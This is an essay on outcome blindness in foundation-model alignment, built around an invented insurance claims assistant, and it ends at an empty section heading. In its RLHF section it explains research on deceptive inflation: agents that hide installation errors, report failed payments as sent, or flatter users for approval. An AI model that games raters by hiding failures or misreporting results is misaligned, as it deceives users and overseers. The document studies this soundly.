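# Aligning foundation models whose real-world outcomes only deployers see

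## Providers, deployers and who sees the results

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can do many different jobs, such as writing code, summarising a doctor's notes or talking to a customer on the phone. The company that trains it, the *provider*, does few of those jobs itself. It sells access to the model or publishes it for download, and other businesses use it. The provider can often read the model's inputs and outputs, at least for a while, but it is much less likely to learn what happened afterwards.

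Alignment is the effort to make a model do what people actually want. A model's *output* is the answer, code or action it produces, and the *outcome* is what then happens to the people concerned. When an output looks sensible but leads to a bad outcome, the people best placed to notice usually don't work for the company that can retrain the model.

Insurance claims are a good case for studying this because insurers keep careful files and a claim can take months. The setting is also common. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* cites survey data in which 88% of auto insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it.

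### From the model's maker to the other driver

Suppose a car insurer licenses a claims assistant from a software firm. The software firm is the *system provider*, which built the assistant on a provider's foundation model. The insurer is the *deployer* because it uses the assistant in its own work. A policyholder who talks to the assistant after an accident is its *user*. The driver of the other car is an affected third person, who never talks to the assistant and may not know it exists, but whose repairs depend partly on what it writes down.

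The insurer is invented, but the arrangement is common. DXC Technology, which runs core systems for 1,100 insurance customers, is one such system provider. Anthropic's *DXC brings Claude to the insurance backbone running billions of policies* describes how DXC put Anthropic's Claude models into its platform, with small agents that each do one job, such as taking the first report of an accident. According to OpenAI (2026), the US insurer Travelers connected OpenAI's models to its own claims systems without a firm like DXC in between, which makes Travelers both system provider and deployer.

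The EU AI Act divides the roles a little differently. Under its definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" may be the developer of a general-purpose model or a firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so the model's maker and the software firm both qualify. The software firm is also a "downstream provider", because it integrates a model into its product. For simplicity, "provider" here means the model's maker and "system provider" means the software firm.

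Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that an actor in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages, and that typically nobody observes all of them together. Downstream firms also have limited information about the model itself. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points out that the AI Act entitles these firms to only high-level documentation, and suggests using written agreements between the companies to cover the rest.

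### One claim, from March to October

In early March the policyholder brakes late, hits the car in front and phones the insurer, where the assistant takes the call. The software firm's code assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the relevant pages of the policy and the caller's words, and sends it to the provider's model. The model generates a reply telling the caller that the policy covers the damage, and a summary for the claims department that lists low speed, bumper damage, no injuries and $1,800 to set aside.

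At this point, the provider has the prompt and the output, and its record will not improve later. The software firm has the same exchange in its own logs, with a claim number attached, and the insurer has the summary in its claim file.

The next day an adjuster, the employee who decides claims, reads the summary, changes one line and approves it. That edit is the first hint of how good the summary was. The insurer's system records it, and the software firm's may too. The provider sees it only if the software includes the corrected text in a later prompt.

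In the third week a body shop takes the bumper off and finds a cracked radar sensor behind it. The bill comes to $4,600. In May the other driver, whose neck has hurt since the accident, sends in medical bills, so "no injuries" was wrong, or at least premature. The insurer reopens the file and pays a settlement in October. Someone at the insurer can now compare the March summary with the final payment and work out what the assistant missed.

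A record of that kind is an *outcome signal*, a measurement of an outcome that someone can link to the output behind it. The link is as important as the measurement. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop similarly argue in *Position* that governments should connect national records of how people use AI with records of incidents and impacts. In the October file, the link is the claim number, which the provider may never have had. On ordinary terms, the provider has also deleted its copy of the March conversation by then, so an insurer that wanted to help would have to send back the conversation along with the payment record.

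The insurer's own view is incomplete. It knows what it paid, but it may never learn whether the other driver's neck got better, or whether that driver accepted a low offer out of tiredness. Some outputs also lead to no settlement. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026), Travelers said its assistant can "help customers make an informed decision about filing a claim". If a caller follows an assistant's bad advice not to file, quite possibly nobody finds out.

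The results that providers publish are the ones that appear early. OpenAI reports that 85–90% of customers who use the Travelers assistant complete their claim filing through it. That figure is useful for judging the first phone call, but checking whether those claims later settled for the right amount would require Travelers' files.

In DXC's case, the system provider has a feedback loop. One of DXC's Claude-based apps calculates the average earnings that determine an injured worker's weekly payments. Anthropic reports that the app was right 80% of the time on the first pass, and that claims experts made the remaining decisions and their review "further trained the model". It is unclear whether "the model" means Claude or the app DXC built around it. The DXC executive Bill Pieroni describes the principle as "Every decision and outcome becomes the signal for the next one." An expert's correction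 is still a judgment made well before the worker has recovered, but it is closer to the outcome than anything in an ordinary prompt log.

### Four forms of access

How much the provider has to go on depends on how people reach the model. The same accident looks like this under four arrangements:

| Form of access | What the provider sees in March | What it has in October |
|---|---|---|
| Its own consumer app | The whole conversation and any rating | The conversation, if it keeps it, plus whatever the user comes back and mentions |
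| An interface with logs | Prompts and outputs | Usually nothing, since the logs have expired |
| An interface with no data retention | Prompts and outputs during processing, then at most safety signals | Nothing about the claim |
| Downloadable weights | A download count, at most | Nothing about the claim |

With a consumer app, the provider runs both the model and the product. The policyholder might ask a general chatbot whether $1,800 sounds fair, then return in April to complain about the $4,600 bill. This is the only arrangement in which an outcome can reach the provider without anyone setting up a channel for it. Under its consumer terms as of October 2025, Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed it to use them to improve its models. But the users who report outcomes are an unrepresentative sample. Someone whose claim went smoothly has little reason to mention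 it, and the provider can't verify the reports it does receive.

Businesses mostly use foundation models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. The provider's record of this traffic is the *usage log*. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for API inputs and outputs, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy. Some features store data for longer. For example, OpenAI's interface for saved conversations keeps them until the customer deletes them. Keeping a log doesn't by itself allow a provider to train on it. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* contains a similar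 commitment for the data Anthropic retains.

Under zero data retention, providers do not keep conversation logs either. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI also previewed a system there that looks for misuse across many interactions and gives the company only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic likewise keeps the results of its safety classifiers when it stores no conversations.

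Anthropic's strongest models are a partial exception, because using them requires 30 days of data retention unless the customer has a special arrangement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes one such arrangement, in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage and warnings go straight to the customer. The automated systems look for misuse such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. They would not flag a car accident summary that was honest and polite but wrong, and they have no access to the repair bill.

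A provider can also release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for download. If the software firm runs the downloaded model on its own machines, no prompt needs to reach the provider. People often recommend open weights as a cure for secrecy in AI, and they do help outside auditors, though Neumann and Singh note that the software around an open model can remain a black box. Open weights also let the deployer examine the model, but the provider can no longer see how it is used.

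It may even be hard to tell which model a product contains. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) cites earlier studies that found poor naming and versioning of published models and incomplete records of their lineage. So even if an outcome is reported, it might not be traced to the right set of weights. Tanjaya and Pratt, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, list the decentralised use of open models among the main obstacles to collecting information on impacts, and recommend research into how to collect it.

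### How human feedback trains a model

Providers train on feedback, and the best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. The provider starts with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. It then collects human preferences and trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Finally, it trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

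The preferences usually come from comparisons. In the standard set-up that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, a rater sees a question and two candidate answers from the model, and picks one. For example, the policyholder might ask what happens next. In draft A, the model writes that the damage sounds minor and the claim should close within days. In draft B, it writes that bumpers can hide sensors and that nobody should settle on a figure until a repair shop has inspected the damage.

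The reward model gives every answer a single number, r. The usual assumption, named the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two numbers determines how likely people are to prefer one answer over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them without further human ratings, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

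The score r predicts which text a rater would pick, and the formula has no term for sensors or necks. AI models now supply some of the comparisons in place of people, but an AI judge reads the same two drafts and has no more information about October than a human rater does.

RLHF is only one part of how providers train models today. Lambert sets it beside training on example answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. In this literature, an "outcome reward model" predicts whether the final answer to a problem is correct, so "outcome" refers to the model's output rather than to any effect of using it in the real world.

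A real outcome could enter training at several points. The provider could show raters the October file next to the two drafts, but only one draft went to the policyholder, so raters would have to guess what the other would have led to. The reward model seems a better place to use the outcome. Lambert describes outcome reward models as learning from answers individually labeled as successes or failures, without needing pairs. A settled claim would fit that format quite well, with the summary as the answer and a label recording whether the insurer had to reopen the file. The provider lacks these labels, though the method for using them exists.

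The final step is less suited to using real outcomes directly, because the model writes new answers throughout this training, and scoring each one by its outcome would require a real accident and a seven-month wait. A provider could also use outcomes before any scoring starts, by finding out which kinds of claim insurers had to reopen and paying experts to write better example summaries for those.

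Usually none of this happens, and the provider instead buys comparisons from professional annotators. In Lambert's example of a typical contract, the data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. Six weeks after the accident in March, the body shop has sent its bill, but the other driver has not yet submitted any medical bills.

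## What it means for a provider not to see outcomes

Providers lack a lot of information about how people use their models. This information matters when it would change which model the provider ought to release, and most of it wouldn't. For example, a provider can train a good insurance claims assistant without knowing the colour of the policyholder's car.

A provider is *outcome-blind* about a choice between two models when the value of their outputs depends on certain facts and none of the provider's signals vary with those facts. These signals include everything the provider can record, such as prompts, outputs, ratings, complaints and how often customers come back. A provider can be blind about one choice and not another. For example, it can tell from its logs whether the assistant answers Spanish speakers in Spanish, but not whether their claims settled for the right amount.

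### Two worlds with the same ratings

Suppose a provider has two versions of the model behind the claims assistant. The confident version tells callers to expect a quick settlement, and the cautious version tells them to have a repair shop check for hidden damage first. Callers rate the answer at the end of the call, and the confident version averages 4.5 out of 5 against 4.2 for the cautious one.

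The provider can't see how the insurer's adjusters work. In world A, they send every car to a repair shop before paying, so a confident answer does little harm, while a cautious one makes a few callers worry and drop valid claims. In world B, the adjusters are overworked and usually pay whatever the assistant's summary suggests, so hidden damage goes unpaid unless the assistant mentioned it.

| | Confident version | Cautious version |
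|---|---|---|
| Average rating in both worlds | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Claims that settle correctly in world A | 90% | 85% |
| Claims that settle correctly in world B | 70% | 88% |

The provider sees the same data in both worlds, but a different model is better in each. Ten million more ratings would only make the 4.5 and 4.2 more precise. Any rule for choosing a model from these data makes the same choice in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the odds of picking each model are also the same in both. A provider that follows the ratings releases the confident version, which in world B leads to 180 more wrongly settled claims per thousand.

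The same point can be put in symbols. Write S for the provider's signals and V(m, w) for the value of model m in world w. The provider is blind about this choice if two things hold:

P(S | m, A) = P(S | m, B) for every model m it can try

V(confident, A) > V(cautious, A), but V(confident, B) < V(cautious, B)

The first line means that the signals look the same in both worlds, and the second means that the ranking of the models reverses between them. If the ranking stayed the same, not knowing which world is the real one would be harmless, as with the colour of the car.

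A provider can still choose sensibly between the two versions if it can estimate q, the probability of world A. The confident version is better on average only when 5q is greater than 18(1 − q), which requires q to be above about 78%. A provider that considers world A twice as likely as world B should therefore release the cautious version, even though that version got lower ratings from the provider. It has to base its estimate of q on something other than those ratings.

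A small number of real outcomes would be more informative than all the ratings. Suppose the insurer sends the provider a random sample of 100 settled claims that the confident version handled. About 90 should be correct in world A and about 70 in world B. If these are the only two possibilities, a provider that concludes "world A" whenever at least 82 are correct will be right more than 99% of the time.

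Real signals are rarely exactly the same. In world B, a few callers might phone back angry, and the average rating might slip to 4.49. The provider could then detect the problem in principle, but for practical purposes it is still blind, because it would have to know that a drop of a hundredth of a point means unpaid repairs and not, say, a week of long phone queues.

### Problems that look similar

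Several familiar problems in machine learning also leave a provider with poor feedback. They have different remedies, so it is worth keeping them apart.

| Problem | In the claims example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed reward | The payment record reaches the provider, but only in October | Waiting |
| Noisy ratings | Callers give a 3 or a 5 depending on their mood | More ratings |
| Raters who lack expertise | Annotators don't know that bumpers contain sensors | Paying adjusters to rate |
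| Distribution shift | The insurer starts covering motorcycles, and the training data were all about cars | Newer training data |
| Missing counterfactuals | Nobody learns how a claim would have gone with the other answer | Randomised trials |
| Outcome blindness | The payment record never leaves the insurer | The record itself, or something that varies with it |

These problems can overlap. A delay becomes blindness if the provider's logs expire before the October record arrives. Expert raters narrow the gap, since an adjuster who reads the two answers will think of the sensors but still won't know whether this insurer's staff inspect cars before paying. Blindness can also hide a distribution shift. If the insurer's adjusters stop inspecting cars in June, world A turns into world B, but the ratings stay at 4.5.

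Missing counterfactuals are the problem most easily confused with outcome blindness, and lending is the standard example. When a bank rejects a loan applicant, nobody observes whether that person would have repaid, so the bank couldn't fill this gap even by sending the provider every file it has. Its repayment records cover only the people it chose to lend to, and a model trained on them learns little about everyone else. The bank could find out more by approving a few applicants at random, at some cost. An insurer can do something similar more cheaply by randomly assigning callers to the confident or the cautious version. To compare two models properly, a provider often needs both outcome records and some random assignment of the cases they cover.

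### The argument and its weak points

The general argument goes like this:

1. Whether a model is aligned depends at least partly on the consequences of its outputs.
2. The same output can have different consequences in different circumstances.
3. The provider's signals do not vary with those circumstances.
4. So the provider cannot pick the better-aligned model from those signals alone.

Strictly, premise 2 must also include the condition that the consequences differ enough to change which model is better. If the cautious version did better in both worlds, a provider could choose correctly on general grounds without knowing anything about adjusters. How often the ranking reverses is an empirical question, and the argument alone gives no reason to think it does so in most uses of a model.

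Anyone can also judge the success of some outputs from the outputs alone. A computer-checked proof is correct regardless of who uses it or why. In claims work, the provider can check whether the assistant added up a repair bill correctly without calling the insurer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a related distinction: in fields with objective success criteria, such as mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules, but much of a model's behaviour involves trade-offs with no universally accepted answer.

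This objection is correct within limits, and the argument doesn't apply to a large and valuable group of tasks. But an automatic check covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Code can pass all its tests and still calculate injury payments from last year's formula. A repair bill can add up correctly even though the shop has billed for the wrong car.

A harder objection to answer is that general knowledge may supply what the signals lack. A modern model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about cars, insurance and neck injuries, and nobody needs the October file to learn that rear-end collisions can cause neck pain that appears late. The objection also has theoretical support. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) points out that raters who observe nothing could still give correct feedback if they knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly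 about how the world works, because they could work out the expected result.

Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic and prove that feedback based on partial observation can leave an ambiguity that no amount of data removes. In the claims example, general knowledge covers bumpers well and may give a fair idea of how adjusters usually behave. It is much weaker on whether one insurer's adjusters have stopped checking summaries since the assistant arrived, because the assistant itself changed their behaviour and nobody has written about it. Some researchers have tried simulating the consequences of an answer before rating it, which makes better use of general knowledge but doesn't add facts about that insurer.

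General knowledge also comes from outcomes that somebody once recorded. Doctors and insurers know that neck pain can appear late because people followed up on earlier accidents. A provider that relies on this knowledge is using old outcome data from other people's cases, which is often good enough. I can't give a figure, but general knowledge probably settles many more everyday choices than it leaves open. Those it leaves open will tend to involve new uses, local practices and effects of the model itself.

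### Conduct or consequences

The deepest disagreement is over premise 1. Some people think a model is aligned when it follows its instructions and a published specification, and that the deployer is responsible for the results. For example, if an insurer tells the assistant to be brief and reassuring, and then lets its adjusters stop inspecting cars, both bad decisions are the insurer's, and the provider has arguably done nothing wrong.

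The best-known specification is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, its business customers and users, even when some people would dislike the result. OpenAI argues that it would otherwise have to train its own view of what is good for society into the models and end up ruling on morality for a great many people.

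When nobody on the provider's side can see the results of a model's answers, clear rules of conduct may well work better than guesses about consequences. OpenAI notes that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation, how its answer will be used or what safeguards exist elsewhere. We judge doctors in a similar way, by whether they gave proper care rather than whether each patient recovered, partly because recovery depends on luck.

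OpenAI has since given consequences somewhat more weight in the Spec. On October 29, 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

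The new text also addresses the gap between ratings and results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which describes the confident claims assistant reasonably well. The passage also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI says the model should raise overlooked consequences and then let the person decide. Mowshowitz still reads the five values as rules of action, and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. That reading seems right. Consequences count in the Spec to the extent that the model could foresee them when it answered, so a model that behaved well in March has not broken the Spec because a neck injury appeared in May.

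But foresight can be inaccurate, and someone has to check it. Suppose one in ten drivers who report no injuries after a rear-end collision later turn out to have one. Then "none reported so far" is a better summary than "no injuries". Justifying that wording, or deciding how much weight to give it, requires a rough idea of the rate, which people learn by following up on claims. The standard of proper care in medicine likewise rests on long records of what happened to patients. So a standard of conduct still depends on outcome data, but the data is needed to write and revise the rules rather than to judge each answer.

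Checking whether a model complies with the rules won't reveal this kind of error. To test its models against the Spec, OpenAI gives an automated grader the Spec, a conversation with the model's response, and a rubric. The grader scores the response from 1 to 7, and OpenAI takes the median of five scores. This is a sensible way to catch false statements or needless refusals. In the two-worlds example, though, the grader would receive the same text in both worlds, so its scores, like the callers' ratings, could not vary with the adjusters' habits.

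Some rules of conduct also refer to effects on people, which makes it hard for a provider to tell even whether a model has complied. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, gives the example of a user who does not recognise that a model has manipulated them. Other failures are visible in the text a model produces. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. A provider that knew every outcome would still have to get the model to follow the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

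One option is to leave outcomes to the deployer. Chan argues that the makers of general models are unlikely to specify behaviour for particular fields, such as how to handle certain legal questions, and that the firms that build on these models have more expertise and stronger incentives to do so. Those firms might therefore publish their own specifications. This is probably the best version of the conduct view, because the people writing the rules would also have the files that record outcomes. An insurer that finds hidden damage in its April claims could add a line to the assistant's instructions the same week, without asking the provider.

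Making the deployer responsible for outcomes solves only part of the problem. An insurer can rewrite its instructions to the model, but if the model keeps drifting back to confident answers, only someone who can retrain it can fix that. The provider also still doesn't learn what the outcomes were, so fifty insurers might each find and patch the same fault while the provider trains the next model with the fault still in it.

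Premise 1 therefore holds in a modest form. A provider needs to know how things turned out to tell whether its rules of conduct are good, even if it doesn't want a model that calculates the best consequences for everyone. OpenAI appears to accept this, since Newsroom America reports that the company plans to keep improving the Spec using research, real-world use and feedback.

### Whose outcome counts

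So far, "settles correctly" has stood in for a good outcome, but the people involved may not agree on what that means. Suppose that a fair settlement for the other driver's neck injury would be $9,000. The assistant drafts a warm, well-written letter offering $3,000, and the driver accepts because he is tired of dealing with the claim. The insurer has saved $6,000 and the policyholder is glad that it's over, but the driver pays for months of physiotherapy.

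The insurer never has to reopen the file, so a training label based on reopened claims would mark the letter as a success. If the insurer shares thousands of such files and the provider trains on them, the model could get better at underpaying injured people. Under the definition, the provider can now see V as the insurer measures it but not as the driver would, and the insurer may not see the driver's version either.

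Providers have rules for conflicts between their customers and their customers' users. In an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, instructions from a "developer", meaning a business that builds on the API, outrank instructions from a user. OpenAI acknowledged that the two may have different goals, and that a model reached through the API cannot detect whether a separate user exists or what that user sees and does. It still gave developers broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive.

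That trust is reasonable for a shopping assistant, because an annoyed customer can quickly go elsewhere. It is less reasonable for insurance. Most people make few claims, so they have little to compare a settlement with and may not find out that theirs was low. The other driver never chose this insurer and can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. OpenAI has also committed to optimising its models' responses for user benefit and not for revenue, but an insurer's instructions reflect the insurer's own aims, and the other driver isn't a user.

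The October 2026 Spec partly protects people outside the conversation. The value of care covers them, and so do the fixed limits that no customer can override, including those on violating the law. Mowshowitz also quotes a fixed rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation. But OpenAI moved the broader principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the fixed level to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though its practical effect may be small. A low opening offer is often legal, so the driver's protection depends largely on how the model weighs care for the driver against the insurer's instructions.

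Small losses are especially easy to miss. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that rules that assess incidents one at a time can overlook harm that builds up across many minor cases. If an assistant's letters lead 10,000 drivers to each accept $300 too little, the drivers lose $3 million in total. Hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $300, though, and the files will show quick settlements with no complaints.

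How to weigh the driver's neck injury against the insurer's costs is a question for law, contracts and, in the end, ethics, and more data won't settle it. But the right data can at least show when the two conflict. An insurer could record the payment, any later complaint and the driver's recovery as separate outcomes, perhaps by phoning a random sample of drivers six months after they settle. The provider could then see when a new model lowers costs but leaves more drivers out of pocket. If the insurer sends only a column marked "resolved", the provider will see the lower costs as an improvement.

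## What RLHF learns when raters cannot see consequences

Providers that can't see outcomes train their models mostly on raters' judgments of the output they can read. This can push a model towards answers that look better than they are, because answers that look good earn high scores. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically when this happens for a rater who sees only part of what a model did. A failed ChatGPT update in 2025 and experiments with simulated users suggest that the problem also occurs in practice.

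### What the rater believes

In Lang and colleagues' theory, a state sequence, s, is everything that happens from the start of a task to its end, and the return, G(s), is its total value to the person. In the claims example, s runs from the phone call in March to the settlement in October. A rater sees only an observation, o, such as the transcript of the call, and has to guess the rest.

The belief matrix B is a table of the rater's guesses, with a row for each thing the rater might see and a column for each possible course of events. Each entry is the probability the rater gives to those events after seeing that observation, so every row adds up to 1. Suppose a rater reads a transcript and gives an 80% chance to a good ending worth 10 points and a 20% chance to a bad one worth −5. The rater's expected return is then 7 points. For any observation o, the expected return is (B·G)(o), the row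 of B for o multiplied by the returns G.

When comparing two transcripts, the rater prefers o to o′ with this probability:

P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + e^−β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected returns in place of scores. The number β measures how consistently the rater picks the option with the higher expected return.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. If that were true, enough comparisons would reveal G exactly, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. But if the rater sees only o, and each course of events always looks the same to the rater, the reward model learns a different function:

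G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

O(s) is what the rater sees when a course of events s happens. Two courses of events that look the same to the rater get the same score, even if one of them ends with someone in hospital.

A model's policy, π, is the way it behaves. Lang and colleagues write J(π) for a policy's average true return and J_obs(π) for its average score under G_obs. RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

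### An installation that fails quietly

Their main example is an AI agent that sets up software on a user's computer. Installing the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card earns 1 point. The agent can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. If CUDA installs correctly, the user gains 10 points, and if it fails, the user loses 5. The agent can also add a short command that suppresses error messages. If the command hides a failure, the user loses an extra r points, because users dislike concealment.

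The rater sees only the log. If the CUDA installation fails and the agent hides the error, the log contains only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. Let p_hide be the probability a rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing such a log.

In one experiment, the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and p_hide is 50%. The rater then values the silent log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure totals −4.

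| Policy | True average, J | Average score, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors lowers the true average by half a point but raises the rater's score by a full point, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. The rater already considers a hidden failure as likely as not, but still scores a silent log higher because a visible failure is certain. Honest logging scores higher only if p_hide, the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure, is above 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% here.

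A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is then to stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point. But stopping produces a silent log, which the rater values at −4.4. The rater scores even a visible failure higher than that, and trying CUDA with errors visible averages −2.5, so RLHF selects that policy even though the attempt usually fails.

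### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define an error for each of these two failures. The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls below G, or zero if it doesn't. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under a policy π, and π_ref is a reference policy to compare π with.

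*Deceptive inflation* means that raters overestimate the policy's results more, and that its score is higher:

Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

*Overjustification* means that raters underestimate the results less, but that the true return is lower:

Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

Hiding CUDA errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and the nearly hopeless installation attempt is an example of overjustification. Lang and colleagues give an everyday example of overjustification in which a PhD student spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. This keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time for planning.

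Their Theorem 4.5 connects the two definitions to RLHF, assuming that each state always produces the same observation. Let π* be a policy that is truly best but does not have the highest score, and let π_obs have the highest score without being truly best. Relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reason is fairly simple. For any policy, the difference between the score and the true return is the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

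J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows and the right side must grow too. That can only happen if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Either change, combined with the changes in J_obs and J, meets one of the definitions.

The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons, training that finds the highest-scoring policy, and a rater who chooses according to expected return. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the rater optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Still, the theorem gives no estimate of how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or how much is lost when it does. Changing the algorithm may not help much, because the analysis also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

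### When the provider knows what raters believe

If the provider knew B, it could try to correct for what raters can't see by looking for a return function that explains their choices given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this works in some cases but not in others.

The choices depend on G only through B·G. So a change to G that averages out to zero in every row of B leaves every choice exactly as it was. Mathematicians call the set of such changes the kernel of B, or ker B. Some of them are impossible, because a return is a sum of rewards for individual states. The matrix Γ adds up those rewards, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some set of rewards could produce. The changes that belong to both sets make up the *ambiguity*:

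ker B ∩ im Γ

Raters' choices determine G, up to a constant, only if this intersection contains only zero. Otherwise, several return functions predict the same choices, and no algorithm can identify the right one without further assumptions.

CUDA is such a case. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command. Suppose the rater thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Success is actually worth 10 points either way, but a reward model that assigned 110 to success with the command and −90 to success without it would have the same average and predict the same choices. Training on that reward model would teach the agent to hide errors, even though the provider had modelled the rater perfectly.

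In another example, the ambiguity can be resolved. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. By default the log records only errors, so raters can't distinguish a successful NumPy installation from no attempt. But other logs reveal rewards that determine the value of stopping after Python, and the value of successfully installing NumPy can then be calculated from the average of the two.

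Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of the two examples, with a simulated rater who followed the theory. Standard RLHF chose a worse policy than the best available in all four. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best policy in three, but it still hid errors in the CUDA case with even odds because of the ambiguity. The other CUDA case was also ambiguous, so the researchers attribute that success to luck, although all ten training runs reached the same result. The theory explains the other two successes, both with NumPy. Because the experiments used a simulated rater and only a handful of states, they support the mathematics but provide no evidence about real raters.

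### After the answer leaves the provider's view

The theory applies to the claims assistant if everything after the phone call counts as part of s. Suppose a rater who knows the insurance business is 80% sure that the insurer's adjusters inspect every car. Using the settlement rates from the two-worlds example, this rater expects 86 in 100 claims to settle correctly with the confident version and 85.6 with the cautious one. If the adjusters have stopped inspecting cars, the true figures are 70 and 88. A policy that maximises the score still uses the confident version every time, because the rater expects it to settle 0.4 more claims in 100 correctly.

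This is deceptive inflation by the definition above, although "deceptive" is a strange word for it because the assistant has no more information about the adjusters than the rater does. The word fits better when an agent sends a payment request, gets an error back and tells the customer that the money is on its way. Lang and colleagues assume that the policy observes the full state, as the installation agent does when CUDA fails, but the arithmetic behind the theorem also works for a policy that sees less, as long as both best policies come from the same restricted set.

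The theory also fits this case only loosely because it assumes that only the rater has a partial view, and that the training process can assign a reward to each state, including those the rater misses. A provider without the October file can't assign those rewards. Even if it knew exactly how much a correct settlement was worth, it couldn't tell which conversations had led to one unless it simulated the later events, as some researchers have tried. So modelling raters' beliefs, which worked for NumPy, would not be enough here.

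Language models also influence what raters believe. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, and leave out cases where an AI system reports its own results. Their example is a system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing. Much of what a claims assistant writes is this kind of report. When it writes "bumper damage, no injuries", it changes the rater's estimate of the damage, so the theory probably understates the problem for such products.

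Real raters also don't calculate expected returns. Some reward a friendly tone or a tidy layout, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people form beliefs about a few important features rather than whole courses of events. A well-informed rater can still avoid the failure. In the example, the rater prefers the cautious version once their confidence in the adjusters falls below 78%.

Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing many cheap ratings from partial views with a few expensive ratings from full ones. An insurer could get the full-view ratings by paying adjusters to review a hundred closed files. Lang and colleagues further suggest letting raters question the model about what happened. That would help with a failed payment request, which the model may have seen, but not with a neck injury that appears in May.

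### Training on simulated users

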